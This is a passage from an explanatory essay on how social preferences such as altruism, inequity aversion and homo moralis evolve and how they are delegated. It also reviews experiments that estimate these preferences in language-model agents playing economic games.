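Alger and Weibull prove that *homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against newcomers that would behave differently, provided that its best reply is always unique. They also prove that if newcomers can be committed to any strategy, a type with a single equilibrium strategy is unstable unless *homo moralis* with κ = σ could also play that strategy in equilibrium. To see why, suppose that rare newcomers play *x* and established agents play *y*. The newcomers earn, on average,

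(1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x).

Established agents with κ = σ already choose *y* to maximise exactly this expression, so newcomers can at best match them.

In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, *homo moralis* never cooperates if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. Between these values, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Selection among siblings, for whom κ = 1/2, would thus sustain cooperation two-thirds of the time. The same thresholds apply to altruism, since an agent starts to cooperate with a defector at an altruism weight of 1/4 and with a cooperator at 2/3.

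Altruism and *Homo moralis* preferences have different effects in the Stag Hunt, where hunting together earns each player 2, gathering earns 1 and hunting alone earns −2. Altruism can't remove the equilibrium in which both players gather, but *Homo moralis* preferences can. *Homo moralis* values hunting alone at −2(1 − κ) + 2κ, which exceeds the 1 from gathering if κ is above 3/4. A κ that high would be stable only if matching were equally assortative.

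For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* treats κ as the probability that each other person independently switches to the agent's strategy. A token given in the four-player public-good game then returns 0.4(1 + 3κ) to the giver, so she gives if κ is at least 1/2.

Under random matching, the stable κ is zero. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) infers that we should expect less morality in markets than in business partnerships if market partners are matched less assortatively. Artificial agents could fall at either extreme. Copies of one company's agent that deal mostly with one another are matched highly assortatively, while agents that serve random customers on an open market may be matched with no assortativity at all.

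A designer can also build similarity into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) represents each agent's genes as a list of ones and zeros and weights other agents' rewards by the fraction of genes they share with the learner. Two agents that share three of four genes have a weight *w* of 0.75, which is enough to make cooperation dominant in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, while sharing only two would not be enough.

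Agents that choose their own partners can create assortative matching themselves. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that a "parochial efficient" type, which favours its own kind and plays efficiently with it, can dominate other types even when preferences are hidden. Altruists who accept any partner give up the protection of assortative matching. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), simulated language-model agents with universal concern for others invited everyone, including selfish agents, to cooperate. The other types preferred partners of the universal and reciprocal types to those that were selfish or cared only for kin.

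### When owners choose the objective

An owner need not wait for selection, because he can choose the objective of the agent that acts for him. Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled it in two stages. Two owners who care only about profit each set a manager's incentives, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's incentives. Each manager maximises

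m × profit + (1 − m) × sales revenue,

where the owner chooses *m*. A manager with *m* below 1 acts as if costs were lower and produces more.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 5 to make. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, both owners set *m* to 0.6 in equilibrium. The table compares this with pure profit maximisation.

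| Managers' objectives | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 11.1 | 11.1 | 8.33 |
| Only the first also values sales | 12.4 | 7.1 | 7.67 |
| Both also value sales | 8 | 8 | 7 |

If one manager is aggressive, the other cuts output, so each owner gains by choosing an aggressive manager whatever the other owner does. The owners therefore face their own Prisoner's Dilemma, although customers benefit from it. A manager that gave weight to the rival's profit would do even worse for its owner, because it would restrain its output and the rival would expand.

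Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell different products and compete on price, owners instead discourage sales so that rivals raise their prices too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise concluded that delegation makes quantity competition more competitive and price competition more collusive.

This makes some altruism towards a rival profitable. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both agents are selfish, each charges 4 and each firm earns 32. If one owner gives its agent a *w* of 0.26 and the rival knows it, the altruist's price rises to about 4.28 and the selfish rival's to about 4.07. The altruist's owner then earns 32.1 and the selfish rival earns 33.1. If both agents have this weight, each firm earns 33.4.

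An agent that takes account of its effect on a competitor may still ignore its effect on everybody else, so a cooperative objective can raise profits at customers' expense and increase social cost. Fershtman and Judd note that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might even be illegal, because it makes collusion easier.

An agent's owner gains from giving it a cooperative objective when others can see that objective and respond in a way that benefits him. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a second mover whose reciprocity is visible earns 3 instead of 1, and a single altruist can gain in a Stag Hunt if its partner adapts. But if players move at the same time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a selfish opponent earns its owner 0 instead of 1.

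The choice must also be hard to reverse in secret. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers' contracts rarely change and that repeated play would eventually reveal them. In the pricing example, once both agents are altruistic, an owner who makes his agent selfish again raises his profit from 33.4 to 33.5 as long as the rival doesn't notice. The owner of a software agent can do this easily unless somebody can verify the agent's objective.

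### Evolving the rewards of learning agents

In the models above, agents immediately find an equilibrium for their preferences. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) instead combined evolution with reinforcement learning in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned a policy from its environment reward plus an intrinsic reward, which a small "reward network" computed from every player's recent rewards. The reward networks evolved on a slower timescale than the policies were learned. Agents with higher environment returns were more likely to pass on their networks, with small mutations.

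The population had 50 policies, and five agents played in each episode. Wang and colleagues compared random matching with assortative matching, which grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. They measured cooperation by time spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average in Harvest.

The shared version changed the unit of selection. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. Policies still competed on their own returns, but reward networks competed on the collective return of the groups that used them.

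| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random or assortative | About 0 | About 400 |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

With random matching, individual networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as theory predicts. Assortative matching didn't help without a reward network, so agents needed both suitable partners and a reward that depended on others. The shared networks did about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. A variant based on agents' forecasts of their future rewards did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to forecast well.

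The successful shared networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents seem to have needed only to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved network had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that keeps others from overexploiting the apples.

The shared network doesn't show that a preference can survive competition between owners, because no agent can leave it or use a selfish network of its own. Individual networks under random matching come closest to an open market, and they failed in Cleanup. Assortative matching needs a reliable measure of cooperation, which the experimenters provided. Every version also assumed that agents know one another's rewards perfectly.

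### Recent work on mixed populations

Committing to cooperate can make cooperators less common. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models AI that makes its users' cooperation credible, which lets conditional cooperators cooperate where they would otherwise defect. But it also exposes them to selfish people, who remain free to defect. Once conditional cooperators are common enough to adopt the AI, selfish types get a higher material payoff in every equilibrium while both types are present. The AI therefore reduces the share of people who want it. The visible reciprocators in the earlier example avoid this because they cooperate only after their partner has.

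Payoffs in Gao and Ventresca's networks also favoured selfish agents, although those experiments included no selection. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents whose objectives ignored the network could act selfishly and gathered relatively more. When agents cared about their nearest neighbours, at least one of the best-connected agents usually ended up with the least. Owners who copied the objectives of the agents that gathered most would therefore have chosen selfish ones.

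Learners without social preferences may sometimes cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents repeatedly adjust how they respond to a partner's moves to raise their own payoff against the whole population. Isolated pairs of these learners end up in mutual defection, but a population with varied learning rates can reach cooperation.

Experiments with evolving populations also need a control without selection. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had the more successful half of a group of language-model agents survive each generation and advise the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the models might have tended to write more or less cooperative strategies each generation regardless of which agents survived.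 Its own experiment includes a condition without selection, which can separate such a tendency from the effect of selection.

### Payments need an enforcer

A fine can protect cooperation even when preferences are hidden. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish second mover gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If an authority catches a share *d* of these defections and imposes a fine *F* for each one it catches, selfish agents cooperate when *dF* is above 2. A fine of 10 works if the authority catches more than one defection in five. Both types then earn 3, so selfish agents no longer displace reciprocators.

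But somebody must have the power to collect the fine, and private enforcers are subject to selection too. In the public-good example with a single enforcer, the enforcer ended with 9.5 after punishing the free rider, while the two givers who didn't punish kept 12 each. If punishment is often needed, agents that leave it to others will spread.

A government can avoid this by paying its inspectors out of taxes, as long as agents can't move beyond its reach. Contracts between agents likewise depend on a court or a platform that can make a party pay. An authority with that power could also inspect agents' objectives and publish what it finds. Other agents could then recognize reciprocators, which reciprocators need in order to outcompete selfish agents.

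## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model acting as an agent has no reward code from which an inspector can read an altruism weight. Its designer gives it a prompt, a written description of the situation and the available actions, and the model replies with a choice. Any concern it shows for others comes from its training and the wording of the prompt, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices, as economists do with people.

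### From choices to parameters

A dictator game gives the simplest evidence, because nobody can respond to the dictator. Suppose a model can take 6 points for each player, or 10 for itself and 2 for the other. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the unequal option is worth 10 − 8β because it puts the model 8 points ahead, so a model that prefers the equal option has a β of at least 0.5. The same choice could also come from an altruist with a *w* of at least 1. Each choice gives only a bound, which researchers narrow by varying the amounts. In an ultimatum game, a responder who refuses 20 points out of 100 has an α above 1/3 under the same formula. A gift in a public-good game is harder to interpret, because it also depends on what the giver expects from the others.

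Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 18 short games in each of 50 sessions, with no memory from one game to the next. They fitted α, β and κ, the degree of morality of *homo moralis*, by assuming that a model makes a choice worth *U* with probability

exp(U/τ) / Σ exp(U′/τ),

where the sum covers all the options and τ measures noise. The best estimates are the values that make the observed choices most probable. For comparison, they used the choices of 112 people in an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger.

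The table shows how often second movers returned cooperation in six versions of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. Ignoring κ, a second mover should return cooperation if β is at least the value in the second column.

| Payoffs (lone defector, both cooperate, lone cooperator) | β required | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |
| 90, 75, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
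| 90, 65, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 90, 55, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 90, 45, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |

People cooperated less as the β required to prefer cooperation rose, while GPT-4o cooperated nearly every time. Its fitted β is 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. But an agent following a fixed rule of returning cooperation would make almost the same choices as GPT-4o. The 0.61 estimate is also just above the highest required β in the table, so a model with a β of 0.9 would prefer to cooperate in all the same games.

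The estimates of α are also hard to interpret. When the offer was 15 points out of 100, and refusing it left each player with 10, GPT-4o refused 46% of the time and people refused 19%. Yet the fitted α is 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people, because a single value is fitted to behaviour in all the games.

GPT-4o's choices stayed the same when Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars. They also gave the prompts to o3-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI reasoning models that work through a problem in steps before answering, and these almost never cooperated. OpenAI has since replaced all three models. Lu and colleagues present their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour and don't claim to have recovered a model's true preferences.

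### Separating preferences from errors

A model might keep its tokens because it gives no weight to its partner's payoff or because it doesn't plan ahead. Suppose each token given returns 0.6 tokens to each player, and the partner copies the model's previous gift. If the model gives 10 tokens in the first of two rounds, it loses 4 in that round and gains 6 in the next. A selfish model that plans ahead will therefore give in the first round, just as a fully altruistic model would, but a selfish model that considers only the current round will not.

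Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and such errors together. In their model, an agent values its own payoff *xᵢ*, its partner's payoff *xⱼ* and an environmental outcome *E* according to

U = m[(1 − a)xᵢ + a xⱼ] − q|xᵢ − xⱼ| + vE.

The altruism weight is *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*), so an *a* of 0.5 means full altruism. A single weight *q* covers gaps in both directions, so the formula can't distinguish α from β. Five further parameters allow the agent to

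- give less weight to later rounds;
- consider only the current round some of the time;
- choose inconsistently between options of similar value;
- tend to repeat its last action;
- occasionally pick at random.

Three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played a public-good game, a game in which players must contribute enough to avoid a collective loss, and a game with a shared resource. Each game lasted up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. The models also answered 15 sets of standard questions in which they divided money or chose between payoffs, with no partner to respond.

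All three models weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own when answering the questions (*w* close to 1), but gave it almost no weight in the games (*w* close to zero). In the final round, when planning no longer matters, they still earned more for themselves than their answers implied, so short-sightedness can't explain the whole gap.

The difference matters when setting payments. For an action that does 14 of damage, the residual tax of (1 − *w*)*h* is zero if *w* is estimated from the questions and close to 14 if it is estimated from the games. Estimates from one game were a better guide to choices in another. When Abels and colleagues applied the full set of fitted parameters to a new game, their predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that a model acted perfectly on its instructions.

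The method still can't separate preferences from errors with certainty, because different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. The study also described each game in only one way, so it doesn't show how much the estimates depend on wording.

### Sensitivity to wording

Some effects of wording are very large. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek-R1 families, most of which now have newer versions. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. An economist who inferred β from these choices would get a different value for each order, even though the payoffs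 were the same.

Changes to the prompt's layout detectably shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes to its content did so in 56 of 111. But a researcher might consider some of the content changes neutral. For example, Qwen3-8B's cooperation fell by 99 points when it was instructed to reason step by step.

Another test offered responders fixed shares of 100 points, from 10 up to an equal split. In the ordinary ultimatum game, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer. No value of α can explain refusing an equal split, because an equal split has no inequality. In another version, the responder got 40 points for refusing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. It may have ignored the new rule, but if the proposer got nothing after a refusal, an altruist with a *w* of 1/3 could also accept 10 points, since 10 + 90/3 = 40. Only one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1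 trained for reasoning, refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest, as a selfish player should.

A model's poor decisions can also be mistaken for a principle. In Shi, Ma and colleagues' *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models assigned tasks to recipients of differing ability, with nothing at stake for themselves. Shi and colleagues concluded that most of the models put efficiency ahead of equality, because they gave most of the work to a few recipients. But a simple rule that favoured the most productive recipients scored 122 for efficiency, while the best model scored 69. GPT-5 shared the work less equally than any other model but scored only 44, so its unequal choices are weak evidence that it preferred efficiency.

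### Contributions over repeated rounds

Bin Tareaf also ran the standard public-good game, with four players, ten rounds and a return of 0.4 per token. The human benchmark is a contribution of 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. Eight of the 11 models with complete results came within 10 percentage points of the benchmark in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and one gave less. The table includes that model, four others and a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators.

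| Players | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50% | 15% |
| Conditional-cooperation program | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell, but it started out contributing far less than people did, so no model reproduced both the human starting level and the decline. A model that matches people in a one-shot game may still be a poor substitute for them over ten rounds.

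Part of the difference may arise because each group consisted of copies of one model, so cooperative models did not encounter the free riders who cause giving to decline in human groups. This is close to perfectly assortative matching, which also protects cooperation in evolutionary models.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, whose contributions stayed flat or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they didn't give less in a round the prompt identified as the last. Teo suggests that they recall a level of cooperation associated with a type of game rather than work out what to do from the current round. The paper is a working draft and covers one family of models, which its developer has since updated.

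Cooperation does decline in other models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play ten rounds of a game in which each agent either contributed 10 points or kept them. The contributions were multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally among the group. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all since superseded, in English and Vietnamese. Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at first, and cooperation then fell, usually faster and further in Vietnamese. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so a stable *w*, α or β can't explain this difference.

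Cooperation rose with the multiplier in all three models. The minimum *w* at which an altruist contributes in this game falls from 0.86 to 0.25 to 0.02 as the multiplier rises, so we would expect the increase in cooperation if agents differed in how much they cared about others. We would also expect it from selfish agents that make mistakes, because they lose 6.3 points by contributing at the lowest multiplier and only 0.3 at the highest.

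Huynh and colleagues also multiplied every penalty in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which shouldn't affect the choices of an altruist or an inequity-averse player. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large became less selfish. The experimenters suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the penalties in one Vietnamese version and tried to increase its own penalty. Fitting a preference model to those choices would misrepresent the mistake as a preference for larger penalties.

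### Choosing a group with sanctions

In the experiments so far, the experimenter decides whether agents can punish one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven copies of a model choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members.

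Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The agents could see everyone's past contributions and earnings but couldn't talk, and names changed every round. The prompt didn't give them a goal.

If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the giver and 1.37 to the others combined. An altruist gives if *w* is at least 0.56, while a selfish agent gives only if it expects sanctions to make up the difference. The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

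| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Near 0% in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
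| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than the other four. But this comparison isn't enough to support the title's claim that reasoning corrupts cooperation, because the models also differ in size, training data and developer. At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more, although average earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. Qwen3-8B cooperated less when it had to reason step by step, which is better evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation because the model was otherwise the same. All the models in the table now have successors, so we can't infer from these results how current reasoning models would behave.

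Agents in the sanctioning group rewarded one another more often than they punished. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o used no punishments. A reward transfers a token from one agent to another without loss, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so the models favored the method that left the group with more tokens. However, rewards encourage giving only if agents receive them for giving, and a free rider who expects no punishment can still keep its 20 tokens.

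### Preferences set by a prompt

A designer can tell a language model which priorities to follow. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 profiles with different priorities and compared the instructions with the preferences they inferred from each model's choices in the games. The inferred value of *a* averaged 0.05 for profiles that called for no altruism (*a* = 0) and 0.93 for those that called for concern only for the partner's payoff (*a* = 1).

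Prompts were less reliable at setting intermediate amounts. Instructions to give material payoffs a third or a half of the total weight produced nearly the same result, 0.47 and 0.48. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. If a dilemma requires a *w* of 2/3, a designer can't assume that a verbal instruction will get the agent to that threshold.

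A prompt can also stop agents from cooperating. Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B always cooperated in Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma until the prompt described them as self-interested, and then they never did. With selfish instructions, the three models in Huynh and colleagues' public-good game contributed between 0% and about 2% of the time. An owner who loses too much from an agent's cooperation can therefore end it by changing a sentence or two of the prompt.

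### Preferences set by training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, so the preference no longer depends on an instruction in each prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with intrinsic rewards based on moral principles. A utilitarian reward counts everyone's payoff, as an altruist with a *w* of 1 does. A deontological reward penalises breaking a rule, for example by defecting against a partner who has cooperated. Tennant and colleagues report that moral rewards made an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some moral strategies carried over to several other games with simple payoff tables.

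Lu and colleagues calculated the best choices in economic games for a self-interested agent and for *homo moralis*, and wrote out the reasoning. They then fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on each set of solutions. Both versions played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game more consistently with their intended preferences than the original model did.

They also tested the two versions outside these games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both favoured saving more lives, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car programmed to do so when the scenario put its own family at risk.

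In a repeated pricing game between two firms, the moral version charged less than the self-interested one. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the selfish equilibrium price and the moral version charged well below it. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both versions charged more than that price, but the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price.

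This result is good for customers, but it isn't what the *homo moralis* formula predicts. In the earlier example of two firms competing on price, both charge 4 if they are selfish. An agent that also considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price ends up charging

12/(3 − κ),

which is 4.8 at κ = 0.5 and 6, the monopoly price, at κ = 1. If only the firms' profits count, a moral agent should therefore charge more than a selfish one. The training clearly changed behaviour in a new setting, but the model may have learned a general idea of fair dealing and not the formula.

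*MoralReason* (2025) is also cautious about claims that these preferences generalise, arguing that Tennant and colleagues' test games are too similar to their training game, and the training too long, to show that the agents learned a moral principle. It adds that both studies stay close to particular games and mainly train the models' decisions, which makes it hard to tell how the models reach them.

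There is less evidence on how such agents fare against selfish partners. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier experiments as showing that moral training can encourage cooperation but may leave models more open to exploitation. How exploitable they are should depend on the choice of reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent keeps cooperating with a defector, as any full altruist would, while an agent that is only forbidden to betray cooperators can defend itself by defecting.

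The original GPT-4o was already exploitable when it moved first, because it opened with cooperation 97% of the time regardless of the payoffs. When the payoffs were 90, 45 and 10, people returned cooperation so rarely that opening with it would have earned about 15 points on average against them, compared with 22.5 for defecting. When the payoffs were 80, 75 and 20, opening with cooperation would have earned 47.5 points, compared with 32 for defecting. An agent that responded to these incentives would have cooperated less often in the first game than in the second.

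### Fines and subsidies

A brief search found no experiment that taxes or subsidises language-model agents and checks whether the payment crowds out cooperation. The closest evidence is from a version of Bin Tareaf's public-good game in which agents could spend 1 point to take 3 away from another. This option usually raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53% of the endowment.

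The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Punishment may have discouraged giving, or agents may have punished more because others gave less. Either way, the experiment doesn't test a Pigouvian tax, because the agents decided whom to punish and the penalty wasn't tied to the harm. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and the possibility of a fine didn't change their contributions.

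The multipliers in Huynh and colleagues' game resemble a subsidy. Cooperation rose when the multiplier increased from 1.1 to 2.9, which raised the giver's own return per point from 0.37 to 0.97. But this also raised the others' combined gain per point from 0.73 to 1.93, so we can't tell how much of the rise in cooperation was due to self-interest.

A proper test would measure cooperation before a charge, during it and after its removal, as Gneezy and Rustichini did in Haifa, and repeat this with several wordings. It would also have to vary what the agents remember. If the model's parameters stay fixed, a charge can change later behaviour only through the text in the model's context, so a fresh prompt that doesn't mention the charge should restore the original level of cooperation. A model that continues to train while it pays the charge could change permanently.
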